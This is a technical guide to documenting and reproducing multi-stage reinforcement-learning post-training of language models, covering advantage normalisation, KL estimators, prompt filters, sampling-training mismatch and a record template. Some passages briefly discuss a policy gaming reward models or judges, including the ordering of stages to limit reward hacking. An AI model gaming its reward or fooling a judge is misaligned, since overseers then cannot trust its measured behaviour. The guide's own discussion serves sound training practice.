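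Suppose a reward model scores seven of eight answers from 1 to 7 and mistakenly gives the eighth a 40. GRPO's own normalisation gives the eighth answer an advantage of 2.44 and the other seven advantages between −0.58 and −0.12. If the pipeline first shapes the scores by standardising them and applying tanh, and GRPO then normalises the results, the eighth answer still gets 2.37, but the other seven range from −0.74 to 0.10. That range is nearly twice as wide, so the policy learns more from the differences between ordinary answers. A rebuild that applied tanh after GRPO's normalisation and stopped there would give the eighth answer only 0.99, so the record should state the order of operations.

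### How the advantage formula amplifies noise

The judge in Rufus-Air's search stage was noisy too, and Chang and colleagues responded by changing the advantage formula.

Suppose 16 rollouts answer one question, 15 of them get the same reward, and the last gets a reward higher by $\Delta$. The high scorer is then $\tfrac{15}{16}\Delta$ above the group mean, and each of the others is $\tfrac{1}{16}\Delta$ below it. The squared deviations sum to $0.9375\Delta^2$. Dividing by 15 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of $0.25\Delta$, so the high scorer's advantage is

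$$\frac{0.9375\,\Delta}{0.25\,\Delta}=3.75$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between rewards. A rollout that found the answer when the others failed gets the same advantage as one to which the judge happened to give 0.1 more than the others. When $k$ of $G$ rollouts share the higher reward and the rest share the lower one, each of the $k$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)(G-1)/(kG)}$, whatever the gap. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the size of the gap.

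| Group of 16 | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout ahead by 1.0 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| One rollout ahead by 0.1 | 3.75 | 0.09 |
| Eight rollouts ahead by 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The prompt filter makes the problem worse because it keeps questions that the policy solves as rarely as one time in eight. At that success rate, about 12% of 16-rollout groups contain no correct solution. Any partial credit in those groups counts as much as a correct solution would in another group.

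Chang and colleagues tested the change with two runs that differed only in this setting. On held-out questions, the run without division scored 55.8 to 64.8 and led at every matched evaluation, while the run with division scored 49.7 to 58.7. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose faster in the run with division, without any matching gain. This is good evidence for a pipeline of this size, but with one run per setting, it is unknown how much the gap would vary with the seed.

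A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 never produces a gap of 0.1, so this argument for removing the division does not apply to a mathematics stage.

Removing the division also changes the effect of the KL coefficient. Advantages in an evenly split group fall by about half and the advantage of a lone success falls to a quarter, so the same coefficient restrains the policy more. Chang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in the search stage. Entropy drifted from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and rose more slowly, to 0.94, with it. A team that restored the division but kept the coefficient at 0.001 would constrain the policy less than the original work did.

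### Rufus-Air's settings and their units

The table gives the main settings for each stage of Rufus-Air. Chang and colleagues report everything except the last column, which follows from the others. A round consists of sampling answers to one batch of prompts and then updating the policy one or more times.

| Stage | Learning rate | Batch | Samples per prompt | Updates per round | Response limit (tokens) | Sequences per update |
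|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 sequences | n/a | n/a | 128K context | 4,096 |
| Reasoning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 prompts | 16 | 2 | 30K | 2,048 |
| Coding | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 128, then 64 prompts | 64 | 8 | 64K, then 128K | 1,024, then 512 |
| Instruction following | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 prompts | 16 | 1 | 16K | 4,096 |
| General tool use | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 48 prompts | 64 | 1 | 32K | 3,072 |
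| Coding as an agent | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 prompts | 32 | 1 | 60K | 1,024 |
| Web search | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 prompts | 16 | 2 | 32K per turn, 128K in total | 256 |
| RLHF | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 768 prompts | 5 | 2 | 30K | 1,920 |

The batch column counts prompts for the reasoning stage and sequences for fine-tuning. In the reasoning stage, 256 prompts with 16 samples each make 4,096 sequences, which are split between two updates of 2,048. Chang and colleagues label the units, but many training programs have a single field called "batch size", so someone could enter 256 as the number of sequences per update and get a batch one-eighth of the right size.

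Even a batch size given in sequences can be approximate. The fine-tuning data has 9.01 million examples, which would take about 2,200 steps per epoch in batches of 4,096, but an epoch actually took about 2,370. The difference probably comes from the longest examples, which Chang and colleagues put in smaller batches to limit the computation per step.

"Step" is just as ambiguous. Rufus-Air's coding stage used the checkpoint from step 33, but each step was a round of eight updates, making 264 updates in all. Nemotron-Cascade's coding stage ran for 64 to 90 steps with one update each. Rufus-Air's stage therefore made about three to four times as many updates, despite having fewer steps.

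The values also vary by task in Nemotron-Cascade. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for RLHF and instruction following, but between 0.8 and 1.2 for mathematics and coding. They tested 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the coding stage. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but led to worse coding performance, perhaps because the policy explored fewer solutions. Higher temperatures gave better results but risked an uncontrolled rise in entropy. In the unified model's coding run, they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 partway through.

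Copying values by hand into a report creates further errors. For RLHF, Wang and colleagues give a batch size of 128 in the main text and 256 in the appendix. Over 800 steps with eight samples per prompt, these batch sizes produce about 820,000 and 1.6 million rollouts, respectively. The main text and appendix also differ on the batch size for instruction following and on whether the first stage of instruction-following training filtered out overlong answers for the models that always reason. Generating the published table from the configuration files used in the runs would prevent these discrepancies.

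### Settings with the same name and different effects

Some settings can match exactly and still make two training runs behave differently, because programs use the same name for different calculations.

**KL penalty.** A coefficient of 0.001 means little without the formula that estimates the divergence, the place where the program applies it, and the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several estimators, including these two:

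$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the sampled token. InstructGPT used $k_1$ and DeepSeekMath used $k_3$. Both equal the KL divergence on average, but they differ on individual tokens. If the policy assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, $k_1$ is 0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.19. If it assigns half the probability, $k_1$ is −0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.31.

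Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, where the differences are larger. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting $k_1$ in the loss amounts to having no penalty, because its gradient is the gradient of $\log\pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples since probabilities sum to one. Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient. Three teams could therefore all report a coefficient of 0.001 when two of them have different penalties and the third has, in effect, none.

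Switching the RL algorithm can also change the KL estimator without the user noticing. *AutoRule* (2025), a paper on extracting rewards from written reasoning, reports that the OpenRLHF library uses $k_1$ for PPO and $k_3$ for GRPO.

The record also needs to identify the reference model, because in a long pipeline the term could mean the checkpoint from which the current stage started or the fine-tuned model from several stages earlier. Chang and colleagues anchored their search stage to the checkpoint from which it started. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalised divergence from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, since its experiments started from scratch and had no earlier model to use. This penalty limits how much the policy changes in each round but allows it to drift any distance over many rounds. The penalty was still necessary in those experiments, because GRPO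 collapsed without it when rewards were sparse.

**Averaging.** In a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900, token-level averaging gives the long answer 90% of the weight, while sequence-level averaging gives each answer half. Wang and colleagues found that sequence-level averaging limited sharp growth in answer length when RLHF was unstable. Chang and colleagues kept sequence-level averaging for search because their trajectories ran from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the longest would otherwise dominate the update.

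"Token-level" can itself mean two things. The loss formula in Nemotron-Cascade divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group of answers, which gives every prompt equal weight. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues describe averaging over all tokens in the batch, which gives a prompt ten times the weight if its answers are ten times as long. The line of code that does the division would show which one they used.

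**Clip range.** Clipping limits how much a change in an answer's probability can affect later updates from the same rollouts. PPO and standard GRPO clip each token's ratio of new to old probability, commonly at 0.2 above and below 1. For reasoning and coding, Chang and colleagues used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips the geometric mean of these ratios across the whole answer. Their limits for reasoning were 0.001 below 1 and 0.002 above it.

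These limits are a hundred times smaller than 0.2, but they restrict a different quantity. A 1,000-token answer reaches the upper limit when it has become 1.002¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4, times as probable. GSPO would almost never clip if the limit were 0.2, and using 0.002 with standard GRPO would clip nearly every token whose probability had changed.

With a single update per round, the new and old policies are identical when the update happens, so the clip range has no effect. Nemotron-Cascade makes one update per round throughout. Chang and colleagues state the clip range only for reasoning and coding. The omission hardly matters for the three stages with one update per round, but search and RLHF make two, so a team reproducing those stages would have to guess the clip range.

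**Truncated answers.** When an answer reaches the length limit, the program can give it zero reward, leave it out of the update, or score the unfinished text with a reward model.

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of each unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward of 0 in the group statistics, then left out of the loss | 1.50 | −0.50 | none |
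| Removed before computing the group statistics | 0.71 | −0.71 | none |

Only the first treatment discourages long reasoning. The word "masked" could describe either of the other two. Chang and colleagues mask the loss on truncated answers in the reasoning stage, where the share of truncated answers grew from about 3% to between 15% and 20%. The difference between those two treatments would therefore affect many groups.

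Wang and colleagues changed how they treated unfinished answers during the mathematics stage of the 8-billion-parameter models. At first, with a limit of 24,000 tokens, 30% to 50% of answers were unfinished. They left these out because scoring them zero would have penalized long reasoning on hard problems. Once the policy had learned to write shorter answers, they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and gave unfinished answers zero. They kept that rule when they raised the limit again, to 40,000.

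They also say the length of each phase depended on how fast the "clip-ratio" reached 10%. The term probably refers to the share of answers cut off at the length limit, rather than the share of probability ratios clipped, as in PPO, because their training never clips those ratios.

**Length penalty.** The name can mislead, because some length penalties also reward short answers. *AutoRule* subtracts (0.5 × length / 300 − 0.5) from the reward, where length is in tokens and 300 is the target. An answer of 600 tokens loses 0.5, and one of 150 tokens gains 0.25. The penalty in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage never adds to the reward, and it starts from the length of the shortest correct answer in each group instead of a fixed length.

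### The tuning history

A list of final hyperparameter values shows what worked once. Another team also needs to know what the original team tried in order to adapt the pipeline or work out why a rebuild failed.

The range of values tested shows how much room for error there is. Chang and colleagues compared learning rates for fine-tuning at smaller batch sizes. Training was consistently unstable at peak learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, while at 1 × 10⁻⁴ or below the loss fell steadily. They chose 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a team could probably double the value safely but should not multiply it by six. The sweep also saves money, since the final fine-tuning run took about 13 days on 64 machines with eight GPUs each.

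Records of failed runs explain settings that otherwise look arbitrary. For software repair, Wang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens before moving to 24,000. A second team might skip the first phase to save time, but Wang and colleagues had tried starting at 24,000 and got worse final results. A useful entry for a failed run gives the settings, the step at which the problem appeared, and the curve that revealed it.

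The record should also state how many runs and how much computation went into choosing each value. If a team tries twenty configurations and publishes the best score, some of that score is luck, so a faithful reproduction will tend to score lower. If the team tried only one configuration, better values may be easy to find.

Changes during a run are easy to lose, because the last configuration file overwrites them. Rufus-Air's coding stage is an example.

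| | First 23 rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Response limit | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Prompts per round | 128 | 64 |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Truncated answers | 11% to 28% | Under 0.1% |
| Training reward | 0.26 to 0.34 | Up to 0.42 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.9 to 74.5 | 75.9 at its peak |

Chang and colleagues raised the limit because truncated answers were excluded from the loss, which wasted a growing part of each batch. The longer limit clearly ended the truncation, but it is less certain that it caused the further gain on LiveCodeBench, because the number of prompts and the KL coefficient also changed and the score had already been rising. For a change like this, the record should include the round, the reason, the checkpoint from which training resumed, and whether the optimiser kept its internal state. A rule such as "raise the limit when more than 10% of answers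 are unfinished" is more useful to another team than the round number alone, because its policy may reach that point in an earlier or later round.

Running several seeds shows how much results vary, although fixing a seed does not make a large reinforcement learning run repeatable. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models trained as tutors, did not fix its training seed and trained each condition only once. It acknowledges that small differences between its conditions could be noise. Its main finding is more reliable, because the tutoring collapsed in every case at every setting. *What Broke & Why* describes a claim that had to be retracted because it was based on one seed and a noisy measure. When runs are too expensive to repeat, researchers should record that there was only one, and list the seeds for data order, sampling and any random choice inside the reward.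 For example, Rufus-Air's coding verifier picks its tests with a fixed seed, so that every answer to a problem is run on the same tests.

The last choice in each stage is which checkpoint to keep, and Rufus-Air's rule varied by stage. For fine-tuning, Chang and colleagues kept step 3,799 of 7,112, because held-out scores had levelled off within the first epoch even though the loss kept falling. For instruction following, they kept the last checkpoint of the planned 90 steps, when the reward was still rising. For coding, they kept the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score.

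Choosing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score and then reporting that score makes a stage look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the evaluation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average. This effect is too small to explain the coding stage's gain of 7.3 points, but it alone might leave a rebuild that kept its last checkpoint a point or two short. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The record should include the scores of all the checkpoints the team compared.

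## Recording stage order, prompt filters and software

Another team could match every number in a settings table and still train a different model if it runs the stages in a different order, starts from different prompts, or uses software that computes slightly different probabilities.

### Where to put RLHF

The Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air teams both wanted RLHF to make answers shorter, but Nemotron-Cascade runs it as the first reinforcement learning stage and Rufus-Air runs it as the last.

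Wang and colleagues run it first because fine-tuning left their models wordy and repetitive. A wordy model can hit the token limit before it finishes a hard problem, so shorter reasoning should help with mathematics and code. The table gives the scores of their unified 8-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Stage just completed | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
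| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Competitive programming | 87.8 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

RLHF added 10.5 points on LiveCodeBench, although its prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. The programming stage added only 4.1. RLHF also added 20.1 points on ArenaHard, and only 2.2 of those were lost over the four later stages. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy generating its own training text, so training continues to reinforce any old behaviour that still earns reward.

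There is less evidence about the order itself. In an early study, Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and code before RLHF. They later found that mathematics training went better and needed far fewer steps when it started from an RLHF checkpoint, but they give no scores for the comparison. The RLHF stage's 12,000-token limit may also have shortened the reasoning as much as the reward model did. A mathematics stage with a tight limit might have the same effect, and their mathematics stage begins with a 24,000-token phase meant to compress reasoning.

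In Rufus-Air, the order of stages mostly follows how easily the policy could game each reward. Chang and colleagues make an exception for instruction following, which uses a judge but runs before the agent stages. They reason that the policy already follows instructions fairly well, so it has little to gain from fooling the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking there. They also noticed that final answers, excluding the reasoning, had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and that RLHF at the end could shorten them.

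Running RLHF last prevents later stages from building on any bad habit the policy learns from the reward model, but it also leaves no later stage to correct that habit. Chang and colleagues argue that this order shortens the time the policy spends optimising a reward it can game. That argument is weaker, because a stage can last as many steps at the beginning of a pipeline as at the end.

They never tried RLHF earlier, and the only part of the order they tested was putting reasoning before instruction following. Instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the fine-tuned one, especially on AdvancedIF, the benchmark with the most complex instructions. They say the whole order worked but do not claim it is the best. Missing measurements make it harder to judge. The SWE-bench Verified score fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent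 stage to 65.6 in the finished model, and because they did not measure it in between, either the search stage or RLHF could be responsible.

Neither team reports scores for the same stages run from the same checkpoint in both orders. Each order may suit its own pipeline. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which is probably harder to exploit than the 8-billion-parameter one in Rufus-Air. The model they trained was also wordy, so it stood to gain from early shortening.

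A team adapting either pipeline therefore needs to know both the order of the stages and the reason for it. If the team knows that Nemotron-Cascade starts with RLHF to shorten reasoning, it can check whether its own model reasons at too much length. NVIDIA itself changed the order three months later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes the best order as "not a universal constant" and recommends looking for the order in which tasks interfere least. Its RLHF stage comes after instruction following, a mixed stage and a distillation stage, and before the stages for long documents, coding and software engineering.

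The distillation stage makes the stage order matter less, because it can restore abilities that earlier stages damaged. The policy writes answers, and for each kind of task a stronger checkpoint supplies a training signal for every token. NVIDIA used three such teachers, all checkpoints from its own training, so a team rebuilding this pipeline needs the intermediate weights or a way to recreate them.

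### Filters that depend on the policy

Because groups with equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal, both teams remove prompts that are too easy or too hard. But difficulty depends on the policy. Suppose one checkpoint solves three problems 0%, 50% and 90% of the time, and a stronger one solves them 30%, 85% and 100% of the time. A filter that drops problems solved never or more than 80% of the time keeps only the second problem for the weaker checkpoint and only the first for the stronger one.

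The table shows the filters in Rufus-Air. A teacher here is a stronger model that attempts each prompt to test whether it is solvable.

| Stage | Solvability test | Test on the policy before training | Filter during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B must earn some reward | Drop if solved over 80% of the time or never | Keep groups with an average reward above 0 and up to 0.8 |
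| Coding | GPT-OSS-120B must pass at least once | Drop if solved in all 4 attempts | None |
| Instruction following | Qwen3-235B-A22B must pass at least once in 4 attempts | Drop if solved in over 80% of 8 attempts | None reported |
| General tool use | Qwen3-235B-A22B or the starting policy must pass at least once | Drop if solved reliably or never | Drop groups that all pass or all fail |
| Coding as an agent | None reported | Drop if solved reliably or never | Drop groups that all pass or all fail |
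| Web search | Drop data subsets that a proxy model almost never solves | Keep if solved in 1 to 3 of 8 attempts | None reported |

When the policy fails a prompt every time, the prompt may be hard or its reference answer may be wrong. If the teacher solves it, at least one answer can satisfy the verifier. Chang and colleagues could therefore keep coding problems that the policy had never solved, hoping it would solve some later. Requiring the teacher to succeed also removes any problem beyond the teacher's ability, even if the policy might eventually have learned to solve it.

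Other teams can reuse the teacher's verdicts because they don't depend on the policy, but the verdicts can change with the number of attempts. A teacher that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts and a 57% chance in eight. Chang and colleagues report the number of attempts for instruction following but not for reasoning or coding.

Chance also affects the policy's results. To score over 80%, the policy must succeed on all four attempts in the coding stage, or on at least seven of eight in instruction following. A prompt that it solves 80% of the time therefore has a 41% chance of removal in the coding stage and a 50% chance in instruction following. Running the same filter twice on the same checkpoint would produce somewhat different datasets.

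Filtering during training adds more variation. In each round of the reasoning stage, the policy attempts 1,024 prompts, four times as many as the update needs, and the program keeps groups whose average reward is within set limits. If each group has 16 rollouts that earn 0 or 1, it qualifies with 1 to 12 correct. As the policy improves, prompts it used to fail enter the training set and easier ones leave. The record should state whether the average includes the length penalty. If it does, a group with 13 correct but long answers, which would otherwise average 0.81, could fall below the upper limit and be kept.

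Wang and colleagues used initial filters that did not depend on the policy being trained. For mathematics, they removed problems that AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved in at least 75% of 16 attempts. For coding, they removed problems that the same model solved in all eight attempts and problems that DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed in all eight. Anyone can repeat these filters with the same public models, whatever base model they are training.

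A fixed filter fits any one policy less well, so Wang and colleagues also filter after every epoch of mathematics training. They drop problems that the policy always or never solved in that epoch, then return each never-solved problem with a probability of 10% and each always-solved problem with a probability of 1%. This keeps about 90% of the training samples informative and requires fewer rollouts than replacing uninformative groups in every batch. An exact re-run would need the random seed for these draws.

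A team should publish the identifiers of the prompts it kept, since counts alone are not enough. Wang and colleagues, for example, give the size of their mathematics set as 18,000 in one place and 14,000 in another. A hash, a short code computed from the prompt's text, works well as an identifier. Chang and colleagues compute one for each coding problem to find duplicates.

The team should also publish the number of successes and attempts for every candidate prompt, including rejected ones, so that others can apply a different threshold. The counts depend on the checkpoint used to generate the attempts, its sampling settings and the version of the verifier or judge, so these should be published too. If filtering continues during training, the log should list the prompts used in each round. Other teams can then train on the same prompts to rebuild the pipeline, but they should rerun the filter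 if they start from a different checkpoint.

### When sampling and training disagree

Rufus-Air samples rollouts with SGLang, which is built for fast generation, and updates the weights with Megatron-LM, which is built for training. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) traces such gaps to differences in implementation. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes one checkpoint as behaving like several slightly different models. The update formula assumes that the policy in the training program generated the rollouts, so any difference in probabilities introduces an error.

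The errors are small for each token but add up. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026), which introduces a new training framework, reports an average gap of about 0.028 per token between the two programs' log-probabilities, or about 3% in probability, and describes this as good alignment. Even if these errors were independent and centred on zero, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would typically be off by a factor of about three.

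One cause of mismatch between sampling and training probabilities is number precision. In the reasoning and coding stages of Rufus-Air, most layers use 8-bit numbers (FP8) for sampling, while training uses a 16-bit format (BF16). Chang and colleagues keep the first three layers in BF16 during sampling and compensate with truncated importance sampling, which weights the update by the ratio of the training program's probability to the sampling program's and limits extreme values. The distillation stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a variant that ignores any token whose ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2.

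Using higher precision in one program does not necessarily fix the problem. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a test that rewarded only shorter answers, which any working method should learn to produce within a few steps. Training did not converge at the default 32-bit precision. The article also cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who removed the mismatch by replacing BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely.

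Expert routing causes larger jumps. GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Even when the sampling and training programs use the same precision, a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router selects, so the token passes through different weights. Chang and colleagues use Rollout Routing Replay, which records the experts selected during sampling and reuses them during training.

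Many agent programs convert the policy's tokens to text after each turn, then convert the whole conversation back to tokens for the next one. The same word can correspond to one token or several, so the training program may receive tokens the policy never sampled. Reapplying the chat template can also alter earlier turns, and software that repairs a malformed tool call may put the repaired version into the training data. Chang and colleagues avoid these problems by passing the original tokens, with their probabilities and routing choices, directly to the training program. They keep the text only for inspection and evaluation.

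### Nondeterministic inference and the cost of removing it

Even the sampling program may give different output when run again. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

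The largest source of variation between runs of the same prompt is the number of requests that the program processes together, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A different batch size changes how the GPU groups its additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that standard vLLM produced 80 different completions when it ran one prompt 1,000 times, while a batch-invariant version, in which other requests cannot affect the result, produced only one. It also shows that the common explanation, that a GPU's many processors may finish in a different order each time, is incomplete, since a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

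The effect on average scores is much smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This kind of nondeterminism prevents an exact re-run but does not necessarily make a rebuild worse.

Besides batch size, the number of GPUs that share a model also changes results, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) show in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports two more causes: the type of GPU and the implementation of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. Not every software update matters, since moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of NVIDIA's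 CUDA software left that paper's results on A100 GPUs unchanged.

Several teams have since made sampling and training agree bit for bit. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams demonstrated this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes matching computations across pretraining, post-training and inference. The table compares the reported overheads.

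| Method | Tokens that match exactly in training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full-determinism mode in verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* | Not reported | Typically 10% to 30% lower throughput, and potentially much more with a reward model |
| SGLang's deterministic mode with a batch-invariant trainer, in Xin and colleagues' test | 9.9% to 63.9% | 47% more time per generated token |
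| Detent, in the same test | All | 3% more sampling time per token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | All, by design | "Minimal", with no figure |

The reward model is slow to run in verl because the program must score one response at a time. Detent is faster than older methods because it keeps the GPU's fast routines and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. In ordinary serving, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM.

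Exact agreement can prevent training from collapsing. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in BF16. Under standard settings, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the AIME 2024 score dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the reward reached 0.843 and training stayed stable through step 600, but each token took 1.18 times as long. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports a similar result from Fireworks, a company that hosts models. In a GLM-5.2 run with a mismatch, about 45% of tokens were clipped and training collapsed around step 20, while a matched run had no clipped tokens and remained stable.

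Xin and colleagues chose a recipe already known to collapse, so their result does not show how often a mismatch between the two programs ruins a normal run. Rufus-Air completed every stage without exact agreement. Logging the gap and recording the corrections is enough for most teams. Exact agreement is most useful for debugging, because it rules out one possible cause of a failure.

It also does not guarantee that two teams will get the same outputs. Detent's guarantee applies only to one model on one hardware and software setup with the same fixed choices. Some FP8 methods are incompatible with Detent because they scale each number according to the whole batch. A live website may also return different pages on repeated requests, which no numerical method can prevent.

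### Sandboxes and outside services

Chang and colleagues leave rollouts with a broken sandbox out of the advantage calculation. Prompt filters should exclude these rollouts too. Otherwise, a task whose sandbox never starts would have a pass rate of zero, and the filter would discard it as too hard.

The record should also include the rule for retrying commands and the share of rollouts spoiled by infrastructure failures. If the connection drops after a command adds a line to a file, repeating the command could add the line twice. Chang and colleagues retry only when they know the command never began. Otherwise they return an error to the policy, which then chooses its next action.

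Chang and colleagues trained with an internal search service to save money, so outsiders would have to use a different one. One option is Serper, a commercial source of Google results, which they used for evaluation. The policy improved in that evaluation even though it had never used Serper in training, so a reproduction that trains with another search service could plausibly get similar gains, though probably not the same training curve.

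Search fees are a bigger obstacle for the filter than for training. The median successful trajectory made about 25 tool calls, and Serper charges $2 per 1,000 searches. If every call were a search, the fees would be about $1,000 for training and about $11,000 for selecting the questions, which took about eleven times as many trajectories. A published list of the 2,200 selected questions would save another team the $11,000.

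For a service that changes over time, the record should give the dates of use, the number of results per query, the language and region, any blocked sites and how failed requests were handled. Chang and colleagues give most of these details for their evaluation setup but not for the training backend. They also shorten long pages with a summariser during training, so the record should include the summariser's model and prompt.

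### Pinning software versions

Chang and colleagues keep their software versions fixed with a container image, a file that packages programs with the libraries they need. They also list the main versions. A short code such as 3714d81 identifies a commit, one exact state of a project's source code.

| Component | Purpose | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Training | 3714d81 |
| SGLang | Sampling | 24c9100 |
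| Strands Agents | Agent loop | 1.50.2 |
| PyTorch | General computation | 2.9.1, for CUDA 12.9 |
| TransformerEngine | Fast model layers | 2.10.0 |
| FlashAttention | Attention | 2.7.4.post1 |
| Apex | Training utilities | 10417ac |
| mbridge | Conversion between model formats | 89eb108 |

This list is much better than a note such as "PyTorch 2.9 or later", with which two installations could end up with different versions, but it is still not enough to recreate the image. Chang and colleagues apply a small set of patches to Megatron-LM and SGLang, so another team also needs those files. The list also omits Rufus-Slime, their own adaptation of the Slime training framework, and they did not record which release they used of Harbor, the framework that defines the format of the coding-agent tasks. Publishing the image with a checksum would cover any of these components installed in it. The GPU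 model and the number of GPUs per copy of the policy need separate entries, because a container doesn't fix the hardware it runs on.

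## Writing the complete record, with a worked example

One record should hold the fields for reward models, judges, hyperparameters, prompts and software. A team should fill it in during the work, because the people who know the answers move on. For example, two people led or co-led three of Rufus-Air's eight stages. According to Chang and colleagues, one is now at OpenAI and the other is a doctoral student.

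### A template in four parts

The template has fields for the pipeline as a whole, each stage, each reward source and the evaluation. "Yes" means a team without the field would have to guess or could not proceed. "Helps" means the field saves time or makes a mistake easier to find.

| Part | Field | Re-run | Rebuild | Extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Base model, with revision, checksum and licence | Yes | Yes | Helps |
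| Pipeline | Stage order, and the checkpoint from which each stage starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pipeline | Weights after every stage | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Pipeline | Code, patches and container image | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| Pipeline | Hardware, running time and outside fees | Yes | Helps | Yes |
| Pipeline | Changes since the last version, and what stayed the same | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stage | Purpose, and the reason for its place in the order | No | Helps | Yes |
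| Stage | Identifiers of the prompts used, in order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stage | Filter rules, with pass counts for all candidate prompts | No | Helps | Yes |
| Stage | Every setting, with its unit, formula and any change during the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stage | Random seeds | Yes | No | No |
| Stage | Values tried and failed runs | No | Helps | Yes |
| Stage | Curves for reward, length, entropy and truncation | Helps | Yes | Helps |
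| Stage | Checkpoint kept, and the rule for choosing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward source | Weights or code | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Reward source | Prompt or chat template, and the part of the answer that it scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward source | Every step from raw score to reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward source | Treatment of unfinished answers and failed calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward source | Test examples with their original scores | Helps | Yes | Helps |
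| Reward source | Known exploits | No | Helps | Yes |
| Evaluation | Benchmark version, prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Any judge or simulated user, with its version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Scores before and after each stage, with their noise | Helps | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Raw outputs | Helps | Helps | No |

The longer lists for reward models and judges fit under "Reward source". The simulated user has its own row because some benchmarks of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. When Chang and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, GLM-4.5-Air's score on one such benchmark rose from 57.0 to 80.7.

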